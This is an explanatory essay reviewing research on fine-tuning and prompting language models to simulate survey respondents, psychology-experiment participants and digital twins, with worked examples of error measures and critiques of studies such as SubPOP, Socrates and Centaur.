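Models give overly uniform answers for social groups, and changing the persona or the temperature only partly corrects this. Fine-tuning on human answers changes the model itself. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) describes prompting as choosing what information the model gets, and fine-tuning as improving how it uses that information. A model told that a nurse votes Republican draws on its existing associations with Republicans. Fine-tuning can correct those associations if researchers have real Republicans' answers to enough similar questions.

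Researchers have trained three simulators on human answers at large scale: SubPOP on surveys, Socrates on social science experiments, and Centaur on choices in psychology experiments.

### Learning a group's split of answers

SubPOP's training objective is cross-entropy, −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ, the same loss that trains base models, except that pₖ is now the share of a group that chose option k. Suppose Pew asked Southerners about congestion charges (the numbers are invented):

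| | Yes | No | Not sure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Southerners | 35% | 50% | 15% | – |
| Model before training | 28% | 64% | 8% | 1.048 |
| Model that is nearly certain | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% | 2.654 |
| Model that matches exactly | 35% | 50% | 15% | 0.999 |

The loss has a minimum above zero because Southerners disagree with one another. Suh and colleagues subtract this minimum and train on the remainder, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.049 for the untrained model. The minimum is constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which model is best. A training step changes the model's score for each option in proportion to pₖ − qₖ, so here it raises "yes" and "not sure" and lowers "no" by twice as much as it raises either of them.

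Researchers can also train on one person's answer at a time. If 35 of 100 people with the same persona say yes, 50 say no and 15 are not sure, the average loss over the 100 answers is given by the same formula.

### SubPOP: new questions and new groups

Suh and colleagues took 3,229 questions from Pew's American panel and computed how 22 groups, such as Southerners, college graduates, Republicans and Muslims, answered them. They trained four base models on these answers, then tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from 14 other Pew surveys and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organization runs.

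With the best prompt, the largest model, Llama-3-70B, had an average earth mover's distance of 0.138 from the human answers to the Pew questions. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.094. Resampling the real respondents gives a distance of 0.031, which is about as low as any model could be expected to go, so fine-tuning removed 41 percent of the avoidable error. On the General Social Survey, the distance fell from 0.160 to 0.096, which is half of the avoidable error. For all four models, the distance on the Pew questions fell by 32 to 40 percent. (The paper's abstract says up to 46 percent, but its results don't contain a reduction that large over the best prompt.)

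Most of the improvement depended on training on the full split of answers. Training the smallest model only on each group's most common answer reduced the distance from 0.173 to 0.163, while training on the full split reduced it to 0.106. Fine-tuning also removed most of the error added by assistant training. The assistant-trained version of that model started at 0.308, far worse than a guess of equal shares (0.178), because it put too much probability on a single option. Fine-tuning reduced its distance to 0.109. On the General Social Survey, the fine-tuned assistant model still did worse than the fine-tuned base model, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

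The smallest model also improved on 23 groups that were not in its training data, including every age group. Fine-tuning removed an average of 43 percent of the avoidable error for these groups and 47 percent for the 22 groups in the training data. The gains were smallest for people whose race Pew records as "other" (28 percent) and for Orthodox Christians (30 percent).

The model could have achieved this by getting better at predicting Americans' answers in general, whatever group the prompt named. To check, Suh and colleagues had it answer as people with one level of education and compared its answers with those of real people at another level. The further apart the two levels were, the more the answers differed, as they do between real groups. The untuned model showed no such pattern. Training had included only two of the six levels, so the model must have generalized, at least roughly,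 to the other four.

Improvement varied by topic. For the smallest model, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a survey about trust in science but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on one about guns. A lack of related training questions explains only part of this difference. No training survey was mainly about guns, but one was about gender and leadership, and the distance on the test survey about that topic also fell only modestly, from 0.175 to 0.120.

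More training data would improve results only slowly. A quarter of the training set already produced about three quarters of the gain. Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07. If the groups stayed the same, that would take about 80,000 survey questions.

### Socrates: new experiments

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on individual answers. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, all from an American program that uses nationally representative samples. An AI agent converted each study's files into personas, experimental conditions, questions and answers. The researchers fine-tuned two models already trained as assistants on 170 of the experiments and tested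 the resulting models, which they call Socrates, on the other 40.

| | Distance from human distribution | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.203 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untuned | 0.205 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning before it answers | 0.166 | 72.7 |
| Socrates (Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned) | 0.151 | 69.5 |
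| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

Individual accuracy here is 100 minus the average error as a percentage of the scale's length, so predictions that are slightly off still score high.

Socrates came 26 percent closer to the human distributions than the untuned model and 13 percent closer than GPT-4o. (Kolluri and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings gives 36 and 15 percent.) But the untuned model was easy to beat, because it did no better than guessing that every answer had an equal share. The improvement was 9 percent over the same model when it reasoned before answering, and 6 percent over GPT-4o when it was given examples. Newer models might do better still without fine-tuning.

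Fine-tuning also lowered the accuracy of predictions about individuals from 72.9 to 69.5. Matching a distribution usually conflicts with predicting individuals correctly. Kolluri and colleagues also paired people who had answered the same question differently and trained the model, when given the first person's persona, to prefer that person's answer over the second's. This raised accuracy to 74.0, but the distance was 0.181, worse than GPT-4o's. The choice of training method therefore depends on whether individuals or distributions matter more to the researcher.

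The gains were much larger when the model had trained on other parts of the same experiment. In a separate test with Llama3-8B, the researchers held out a quarter of the experimental conditions, and fine-tuning lowered the distance from 0.219 to 0.063, below the 0.090 for resampled human answers. When they held out questions instead, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.114.

The result for new conditions is less impressive than it looks, because many treatments barely change people's answers. Repeating the distribution of answers from the other conditions might do nearly as well, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't include that comparison. Li and Ji also found that realistic answers don't guarantee accurate treatment effects.

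### Centaur: choices in psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues turned 160 psychology experiments into text for *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). The dataset, Psych-101, records 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks such as gambling, remembering and learning categories. Each transcript contains the instructions, followed by everything the participant saw and chose in each trial. Centaur therefore predicts a person's next choice mainly from the person's earlier choices and the results of those choices, without needing a demographic persona.

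The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B and left its original parameters unchanged. They added new parameters, equal to 0.15 percent of the model, and trained these on the participants' choices but not on the surrounding text. Training took five days on one graphics processor.

They held out 10 percent of the participants, along with several whole experiments. The table gives the typical probability (geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choice a person made, calculated from the reported losses. The cognitive models are conventional mathematical models that psychologists designed for specific tasks.

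| What was new | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A third option in a gambling task | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | – |

For new participants, Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. It also beat untuned Llama in every test, but the result for logical reasoning is weak. The questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five options, so guessing evenly among them would give 20 percent accuracy.

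A harder test lets the model continue from its own choices instead of a real person's. Binz and colleagues did this in three tasks. In one, Centaur reproduced the range of learning strategies that people use, not just the average one. They also found that Centaur's internal states predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. They presented Centaur as a step toward a unified theory of the human mind.

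### Does Centaur use the instructions?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur relied on statistical patterns in the transcripts instead of understanding the tasks. They tested it on the four tasks where it had done best, after removing the instructions, replacing them with an order to always choose the key J, or removing everything from the prompt except the participant's choices.

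Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions and with the misleading ones, and on two tasks when given only the choices. Liu and Ding also cite an earlier test, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, in which Centaur kept a large lead over the cognitive models after the researchers removed crucial information from the instructions. However, Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than with any of Liu and Ding's altered ones, so it uses some of the missing information.

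The misleading instruction is a weak test of a model that predicts people's choices. The transcript below it still showed what real participants had chosen under the original instructions, so a good model should predict that they would continue in the same way rather than switch to J every time. Removing the instructions also leaves clues to the task. In a task about planting trees, for example, the remaining text described each tree and how many points planting it would have earned.

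The test with only the choices is harder to dismiss. Centaur must have used regularities such as people's tendency to repeat a choice or to alternate. These are real human habits and using them improves predictions, but a researcher could not use them to predict how people react to new instructions. Researchers could test whether Centaur can do that by, for example, asking real participants to earn as few points as possible and checking whether Centaur's predictions change as the participants' choices do.

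*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough, that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions, and that predicting behavior doesn't explain it. Critics in a 2025 *Science* news article pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behavior shows that a model works like the mind. A company that only wants predictions can ignore whether the model explains behavior, but superhuman memory would make the predictions wrong.

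Binz and colleagues had not responded to Live Science's questions by the time it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, its article on the dispute. Their original tests provide a partial defense. Centaur predicted choices in experiments it had never seen, so it can't simply have memorized the training data, and Liu and Ding did not apply their changes to those experiments. But habits like repeating a choice could also carry over to new experiments. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the approach but do shift the burden of proof.

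### Training on a pilot sample

Few companies have millions of answers on their topic, but many run a small pilot survey before a large one. Kolluri and colleagues found that most of the benefit of fine-tuning came from the first 10 percent of participants, or about 190 people in an average experiment. But they trained on samples of this size from 170 experiments at once, so the result doesn't show how much a single pilot would help.

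Choi and colleagues ran a single pilot in 2026, using the Korean survey on COVID-19 claims. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the answers of 74 people and had it predict those of the other 1,392. One version of the model wrote its answer as text, while the other used a small added classifier to give a probability for each possible answer.

The version with the classifier did much better than the text version. Its distance from the real distribution of discernment scores was 0.17, compared with 0.63 for the text version and 0.23 for the best prompt. It also scored highest on reproducing how discernment relates to personal traits (0.85) and on ranking individuals (0.37), though its uncertainty intervals on both measures overlapped with those of the best prompt (0.80 and 0.31). A correlation of 0.37 means the predictions account for only about 14 percent of the differences between people.

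The model was much less reliable for some groups. Among conservatives, the score for relationships with traits fell from 0.85 to 0.40, with an uncertainty interval from 0 to 0.65. Conservatives made up about 15 percent of the other respondents, so the pilot probably included only about 11 of them. A larger pilot might fix this, but Choi and colleagues tested only one sample and ran the training once. They also did not test whether the language model does better than an ordinary regression fitted to the same 74 people. Researchers could also correct the estimates statistically without retraining the model, but they would need human answers from outside the pilot, because a model that has memorized the pilot answers makes no errors on them.

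### How far the training carries over

The systems used different models and data, but for SubPOP and Socrates it is possible to calculate how much of the avoidable error fine-tuning removed in each kind of test:

| What was new | System | Avoidable error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in a known experiment | Socrates | All |
| Questions in a known experiment | Socrates | 80% |
| Whole experiments | Socrates | 68% |
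| Questions from another survey organization | SubPOP | 50% |
| Groups and questions | SubPOP | 43% |
| Questions from the same survey organization | SubPOP | 41% |

In Socrates, the benefit of tuning shrinks as the test moves further from the training data. Its figures are higher than SubPOP's partly because its untuned models did no better than guessing that every answer gets an equal share. The figure for whole experiments falls from 68 to 37 percent when the comparison is with the same model using reasoning.

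Fine-tuning has improved predictions for new people, questions and American groups, and for new experiments like those in the training data. Socrates and SubPOP have not shown that it works in other countries or for answers in people's own words, and Centaur has not shown that it can predict how people respond when instructions change.

There is also little evidence on whether simulators can follow changes in opinion over time. Suh and colleagues leave this question open for their models. A polling firm needs a model trained on past surveys that can predict the next one, but 12 of the study's 14 Pew test surveys were older than all of the training surveys.

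## Predicting the results of survey experiments

A polling firm can also use its surveys for experiments. Suppose it wants to know whether more people would support a congestion charge if they knew the money would pay for buses. It shows a sentence about buses to a randomly chosen half of its sample, the treatment group, and nothing to the other half, the control group. The treatment effect is the difference between the two averages:

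> Effect = average answer in the treatment group − average answer in the control group

Suppose 38 percent of the real control group and 41 percent of the real treatment group support the charge, an effect of 3 points. A simulation that puts these figures at 50 and 53 percent overstates support by 12 points, but it gets the effect right because the same error in both groups cancels out. Simulated experiments could therefore be accurate even when simulated polls are not. The errors cancel only if they are equal, though, and when nearly all simulated respondents give the same answer, as they often did in the Pew simulation, a treatment has little room to change the result.

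### Homo silicus and the Turing Experiments

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), John Horton proposed that economists give a language model preferences and information, then observe its choices. He called such a model *homo silicus*, after *homo economicus*, the rational, self-interested person in economic theory. One of his experiments repeated a classic question about whether it is fair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels after a snowstorm. GPT-3's answer changed with both the new price and the political views Horton assigned to it. He saw such simulations as a cheap way to explore an idea before testing it on people.

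In the same year, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai introduced "Turing Experiments", in which a model simulates a whole group of participants in a known study. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, the experiments covered behavioral economics, the psychology of language, social psychology and collective intelligence. Each simulated person was only a "Mr." or "Ms." with a surname from a racially diverse list based on census data, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, a forum post that reviews this research. One of the experiments was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Larger models tended to behave more like people.

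The exception was the experiment on collective intelligence, which asked for facts such as the melting point of aluminum. Real people's guesses vary widely, though the median is often accurate. Some of the larger assistant-trained models gave the exact answer for most of the simulated people. The researchers called this "hyper-accuracy distortion". Three years later, Pew's simulated respondents also knew too many facts.

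These early experiments used a few famous studies, so a model could have learned the results from its training text.

### Seventy experiments and 469 effects

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, July 2026). They built an archive of 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. Every experiment used a nationally representative American sample and was preregistered, meaning that its researchers put their plans on record before collecting the data.

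GPT-4 received a profile of an invented participant, the material that people in one condition of the experiment had seen, and the survey question with its answer scale. It then estimated how this person would respond. The profiles gave age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, an article about the study in the German newspaper taz. The researchers predicted the effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions, as they would with real people's answers.

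Real experiments need random assignment because each person can be in only one condition, and chance is the best way to make the groups alike. In a simulation, the researcher sets the condition through the text of the prompt. The same profile of a nurse from Ohio can appear once with the sentence about buses and once without it, so the two simulated groups can be identical in every recorded trait.

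The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Some prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well, so other researchers can repeat the test without depending on a company that may change or retire its model. Stanford University (2025) reported a correlation of 0.85 for this research, but that number comes from an earlier version, the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues calculated it from 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The archive changed before publication, so the number doesn't describe the final results.

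Noise in the human data makes the predictions look less accurate than they are. The experiments averaged about 1,700 participants. With two groups of 850 and support near 50 percent, chance alone can move the measured effect by up to 5 points in either direction. Many real effects are smaller than that, so even exact predictions of the true effects would not correlate perfectly with the measured ones.

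Pooling effects across experiments can make predictions look better than they are. Suppose three messages in one experiment raise support by 10, 11 and 12 points, and three in another raise it by 1, 2 and 3 points. A model predicts 12, 11 and 10 for the first experiment and 3, 2 and 1 for the second. The correlation across all six effects is 0.94, even though the model ranks the messages within each experiment in reverse order. The model correctly predicts which experiment has larger effects, but a firm choosing among messages for one campaign needs to know which message works best.

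Ashokkumar and colleagues also used a second archive that is closer to the firm's problem. It contains 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many treatments at once, usually with the same control group and outcome. The correlations were lower in this archive, which is partly to be expected because treatments designed for the same purpose often have similar effects, and small differences are harder to predict.

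### Studies the model could not have seen

Many studies in the main archive were published after GPT-4's training cutoff. The correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the actual results remained high for those that had not been posted online by that date either, so memorization does not explain its success on these experiments.

An unpublished experiment can still test a familiar idea, though. Social scientists have long studied how party labels and personal stories affect opinions, so a new experiment on either may give a similar result. Lehr (2024) tested ChatGPT as a research assistant in four studies and found that it could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data. The two findings are compatible if models can apply known patterns to new experiments but can't predict results that depart from those patterns. This limitation would matter because researchers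 learn the most from results they did not expect.

### Comparison with human forecasters

A high correlation would mean little if anyone could guess the results, so Ashokkumar and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people who forecast the same effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled human forecasts in the main archive and the pooled expert forecasts on the megastudies. This was a demanding comparison because pooling averages many people's forecasts, which cancels out much of their individual error and usually makes the average more accurate than a typical member of the group.

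*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for a single large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. GPT-3.5's forecasts correlated at only 0.07, so little can be inferred about newer models from the results of older ones. The models forecast the findings directly, which may not require simulating participants.

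Matching the experts on the megastudies is less impressive, because the experts were not very accurate there either. Still, a firm that must choose between messages today can run a model in minutes, while recruiting dozens of experts takes time and money.

It need not choose one or the other. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, as Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who was not involved in the study, points out. This happens when the two make different mistakes. If both have equally large errors and the errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the two forecasts changes the mean squared error as follows:

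> Error of the average = Error of one forecast × (1 + ρ) / 2

With a correlation of 0.5, for example, averaging reduces the squared error by a quarter. It does not correct mistakes that people and GPT-4 share, such as expecting effects that were much too large.

### Twice the real effect

GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. To see why this is compatible with a high correlation, suppose the polling firm tests five messages about the congestion charge. The table shows how much each changes support, in percentage points (all numbers are invented):

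| Message | Real effect | Simulated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income drivers would get a discount | +4 | +8 |
| The money would pay for buses | +3 | +6 |
| The air would be cleaner | +2 | +4 |
| Trips would be faster | +1 | +2 |
| Other countries already do this | −1 | −2 |

The simulation ranks the messages perfectly, and the correlation is 1, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number does not change a correlation. Yet the average error is 2.2 points, the same as if the firm had predicted that no message would have any effect. Any simulation that exactly doubles every effect has the same average error as predicting zero throughout, since if the true effect is 3 points, predictions of 6 and 0 are both off by 3.

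A correct ranking is enough if the firm has already decided to run a campaign and only has to choose the message, or if it wants to pick two of the five messages to test on real people. Knowing the sign also helps, because the firm can then avoid the last message, which would backfire.

The size of the effect matters when the firm decides whether to run the campaign. If the campaign must raise support by at least 5 points to be worth its cost, two messages meet that threshold in the simulation, but neither does in reality.

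An exaggerated effect can also lead to too small a sample when planning a real experiment, just as too little variation did in the example from Bisbee and colleagues. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the 3-point effect of the bus message, the firm needs about 4,400 people in each group when support is near 50 percent. If it trusts the simulated 6 points, it will recruit only about 1,100 per group. Its chance of detecting the real effect will then be less than a third, and it may drop a message that works.

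Dividing every simulated effect by two corrects the results in the table, because all five messages' effects are exaggerated by the same factor. In practice, the exaggeration may be larger for some topics than for others, and an average factor from 70 American experiments may not suit a particular campaign. The firm could estimate its own factor by testing a few messages on real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also favors combining predictions with data from human participants over replacing the participants.

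The reason for the doubling is not clear. Part of it may be that a simulated participant always takes the whole message into account, while real people skim, get distracted or already know the argument, which would make real effects smaller. But human forecasters, who weren't simulating anyone's reading, also exaggerated the effects, so the doubling must have another cause too. Forecasters may focus on the one thing that differs between the conditions and forget how little a single message matters in someone's life. A model that learned from what people write about persuasion could make the same mistake.

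### Effects that people did not show

Predicting the size of an effect is different from deciding whether it exists. Psychologists usually decide whether an effect exists with a significance test, which checks whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Several teams have applied such tests to simulated participants. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5, and the model reproduced only three of the eight original results they could analyze.

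Later models did much better. *A Large-Scale Replication of Scenario-Based Experiments* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2025) repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 in place of the human participants. Participants in these experiments read about a situation, such as a manager criticizing an employee, and say how they would react.

| Result in the original study | Result with simulated participants |
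|---|---|
| Significant main effect | Reproduced in 73 to 81 percent of cases |
| Significant interaction | Reproduced in 46 to 63 percent of cases |
| No significant effect | Significant effect in 68 to 83 percent of cases |

A main effect is the overall effect of one factor, such as the manager's criticism. In an interaction, the effect of one factor depends on another, for instance if criticism hurts new employees more than experienced ones. *The AI interviewer* reports that an earlier version of the study, which used GPT-4 alone on 154 experiments, reproduced 76 percent of the main effects and 47 percent of the interactions. Interactions are harder because the model has to predict how an effect differs between situations, not just its general direction. The models also did worse on sensitive topics such as race, gender and ethics.

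The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for anyone who wants to replace participants with models. The models were about as likely to produce a significant effect when the original study had found none as they were to reproduce an effect that the study had found. A significant result in a simulation is therefore very weak evidence that people would show the effect. Its direction is more informative, since an effect counted as reproduced only if it had the same direction as the original.

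Some of these false positives may come from flattening. Suppose two groups of 200 people rate a manager on a scale from 0 to 10, and their averages differ by 0.2. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, and the result is far from significant. In Lam and colleagues' Singaporean simulation, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the human one. A quarter of 2 is 0.5, which would reduce the standard error to 0.05. The same difference would then be four times its standard error and highly significant.

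The same arithmetic inflates standardized effect sizes, which divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation. In this example, the effect rises from 0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations although the difference has not changed. Cui and colleagues found standardized effects two to three times as large as the human ones. Some of that excess could come from the model's answers varying too little rather than its reactions being too strong. If so, a firm that measures effects in points would be wrong to halve the model's estimates.

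Some of the effects counted as false positives may be real, because the original study may have had too few participants to detect them. Cui and colleagues also note that the simulated data contain less noise. But a researcher can't tell from the simulation which of the new effects are real. Simulated participants cost almost nothing to add, and with enough of them even tiny differences become significant. Significance then shows only that the change in wording affects the model's answers.

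### Published studies, short texts and stated opinions

The kinds of experiments in these tests may make simulation look more accurate than it is. Journals prefer significant results that fit a clear hypothesis. If most published effects go in the direction the researchers predicted, a model can do well by inferring what they hoped to find, which is often obvious from the materials. This concern applies directly to the results of Cui and colleagues, who took their experiments from the published literature.

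Ashokkumar and colleagues' main archive reduces this problem in two ways. Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to change their hypotheses or analyses after seeing the data, and many of the studies had not been published when GPT-4's training text ended. But the materials still contain clues to a study's purpose. If a study presents a moving story about a refugee family and then asks a question about refugees, both a participant and a model can infer what it is testing.

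Text stimuli are a second advantage for the model. Stanford University mentions that participants in such research may read a text, watch a short video or take part in a game. A language model can read the same text as the participants, but it would need a description of a video, and whoever writes that description decides what is important in the video. The model also can't feel the time pressure or embarrassment that a game with other people may cause. Bickley accordingly limits the good results to text-based survey experiments in the United States.

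A third advantage is that survey experiments measure what people say rather than what they do. Someone who has just read an argument for vaccination can easily change their answer from "unlikely" to "likely", but getting vaccinated also requires an appointment and an afternoon off. Text about vaccination contains much more about people's opinions than about whether they kept their appointments, so self-reported outcomes are closer to what the model learned.

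Ashokkumar and colleagues come closest to addressing the last two points with the megastudies. taz describes these as field experiments, which measure what people do in their ordinary lives, such as whether they go to the gym more often after a reminder. It reports that GPT-4's predictions were considerably less accurate there. However, expert forecasts were no better, so these effects may be hard for anyone to predict.

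More direct evidence comes from Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), who built an automated system to predict the results of 276 field experiments from leading economics research. It was right about 78 percent of the time, according to *The AI interviewer*. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a similar system that had GPT-4 choose between possible outcomes of 319 field experiments. It was also right about 78 percent of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and on those outside Western countries. Choosing the right conclusion is easier than estimating the size of an effect, and these experiments were also published, so the concerns about recall and obvious hypotheses also apply here.

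In the main archive, GPT-4 generally did well across demographic groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. In Pew's synthetic poll, though, Republicans were among the groups with the largest errors. The two results are compatible because the model, questions and method all differed, and because a simulation can misjudge a group's opinions and still predict how they change.

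### Choosing which messages to test

Ashokkumar and colleagues present simulation as an addition to experiments on people. They surveyed 460 social scientists about how they would probably use simulation and which risks they saw, then drew on their own archives to test several of the uses, including pilot testing, choosing between treatments, and finding published effects that researchers should check again. To find such effects, a researcher could look for studies that report a large effect where the simulation shows almost none. A mismatch doesn't prove the study wrong, because the model may have missed something new, but it helps researchers decide which studies to repeat first.

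If researchers use simulation only to choose which treatments to test, and drop every treatment with a small predicted effect, they will never discover the ones that the model underestimates. They could guard against this by also testing a few randomly chosen treatments, which would show how often this screening excludes effective treatments.

Publishing simulated results as findings would be riskier. Josef Brüderl, a professor at LMU Munich quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which simulated data produce results that shape the next round of simulated data. An incorrect effect could then look better established each time a new model reproduced it, even though no one had tested it on people.

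The ability to rank messages also helps people who want to do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley explains that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing collection. That person's request can look exactly like one from a public health researcher who wants to know which rumors to answer first.

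## Digital twins of individual people

Digital twins are supposed to predict how particular people would respond, whereas a simulated experiment can predict the average effect of a message without being right about any individual. Pew used twins to estimate public opinion, but a company could also ask its customers' twins about a new product to predict which customers would buy it. Two large tests of digital twins seem to contradict each other. Park and colleagues (2024) reported that their twins matched people's survey answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when surveyed again. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that the answers of twins and people correlated at only 0.20 on average.

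### Two hours with an AI interviewer

Park and colleagues took their interview script from the American Voices Project, which records Americans' life stories and views. Using an outside script reduced the risk of choosing questions that suited the later tests. A language model read each transcribed answer, kept notes on the person, and decided whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. On average, it added 82 follow-up questions to the 99 in the script.

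Turning an interview into a twin takes little further work. In the current version, the researchers give the model only the transcript, an instruction to answer exactly as this person would, and up to four survey questions. The original version also included "expert reflections" on the person, like those in Pew's synthetic poll.

After the interview, participants completed the General Social Survey, a personality test, five economic games with real money and five experiments. Two weeks later, 1,052 of them did everything except the interview again. They repeated 79.5 percent of their answers to the General Social Survey. Twins built from interviews matched 69.4 percent of the original answers, so their normalized score is:

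> 69.4 / 79.5 = 0.87

The last column of the table uses a stricter scale, on which always guessing the most common answer scores 0 percent and matching people's own consistency scores 100 percent.

| Basis for the answer | Accuracy | Divided by retest consistency | Progress beyond the common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
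| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The score for interviews rose from 85 percent in 2024 to 0.87, but the model changed from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 and the test became harder. Park and colleagues had planned to score 177 questions, but they now leave out 27, such as marital status and party, because the interview asked almost the same thing. Including them would raise the interview twins' accuracy by 2.9 points. On the remaining 150 questions, GPT-4o scores 65.6 percent with interviews, or about 0.83 after dividing by retest consistency, so the newer model has more than made up for the harder test.

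The researchers share the survey answers with other academics but not the interviews, so outsiders can't rebuild the twins built from them. After the researchers had designed the study and collected the data, three of them founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behavior.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset with more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. The questions took nearly two and a half hours to answer and covered personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, common errors of judgment and willingness to pay for products. In an earlier test by Toubia and colleagues, twins built from these data reached 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of people's consistency with their own answers when retested. But that test used well-known tasks and did not compare the twins with simpler personas.

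The new test, called a mega-study, combines 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes in total. Of the people in the dataset, 1,784 took part in at least one study between April and June 2025. They answered questions about activities such as sharing an article, applying for a job, or being assessed by a hiring algorithm. GPT-4.1 then acted as each person's twin and answered the same questions, with all of that person's earlier answers from the dataset in the prompt.

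Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale, as in the tests of Socrates. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
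| Only the question | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full profile improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a generic model that knew nothing about the person, and its lead over the demographic personas could be chance. It improved the correlation more clearly. (The generic model's correlation isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

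A correlation of r can be translated into the chance that twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order. If the answers follow a normal distribution, this chance is:

> P = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.197, the result is 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A company could use such twins to find a slightly more promising group of customers, but it would learn little about any one customer.

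Changing the model did not help much. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset, and Centaur. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

### The same accuracy with and without individual differences

High accuracy and a low correlation can occur together because accuracy also rewards getting right what people have in common. Suppose four customers say how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 7 (the numbers are invented):

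| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | – | – |
| Same answer for everyone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.917 | None |
| First set of twins | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Second set of twins | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 | 0 |

Giving the same answer for everyone is the most accurate because all four customers like the product, but it can't show who likes it most. The two sets of twins are equally accurate, since every answer is off by one point, but only the first set ranks the customers correctly.

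Peng and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues' original study computed a different kind of correlation, across questions for each person, which can be high even if all the twins are identical. Suppose Anna scores 2, 3 and 4 on three personality traits, and Ben scores 3, 4 and 5. If both twins score 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, each has a correlation of 1 with its own person, because its scores differ from trait to trait in the same way. But the twins' scores don't reflect that Ben scores higher than Anna on all three traits.

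The latest revision of Park and colleagues' paper reports both kinds of correlation. For the personality test, the interview twins' correlation is 0.83 within each person but 0.56 across people. For the economic games, it is 0.48 within each person and 0.11 across people, which is even lower than the average in the mega-study. The choice of correlation also changes which twins look better in the games. Demographic twins do better within each person (0.56), mostly because they predict which games people tend to be generous in, but they barely distinguish between people (0.04).

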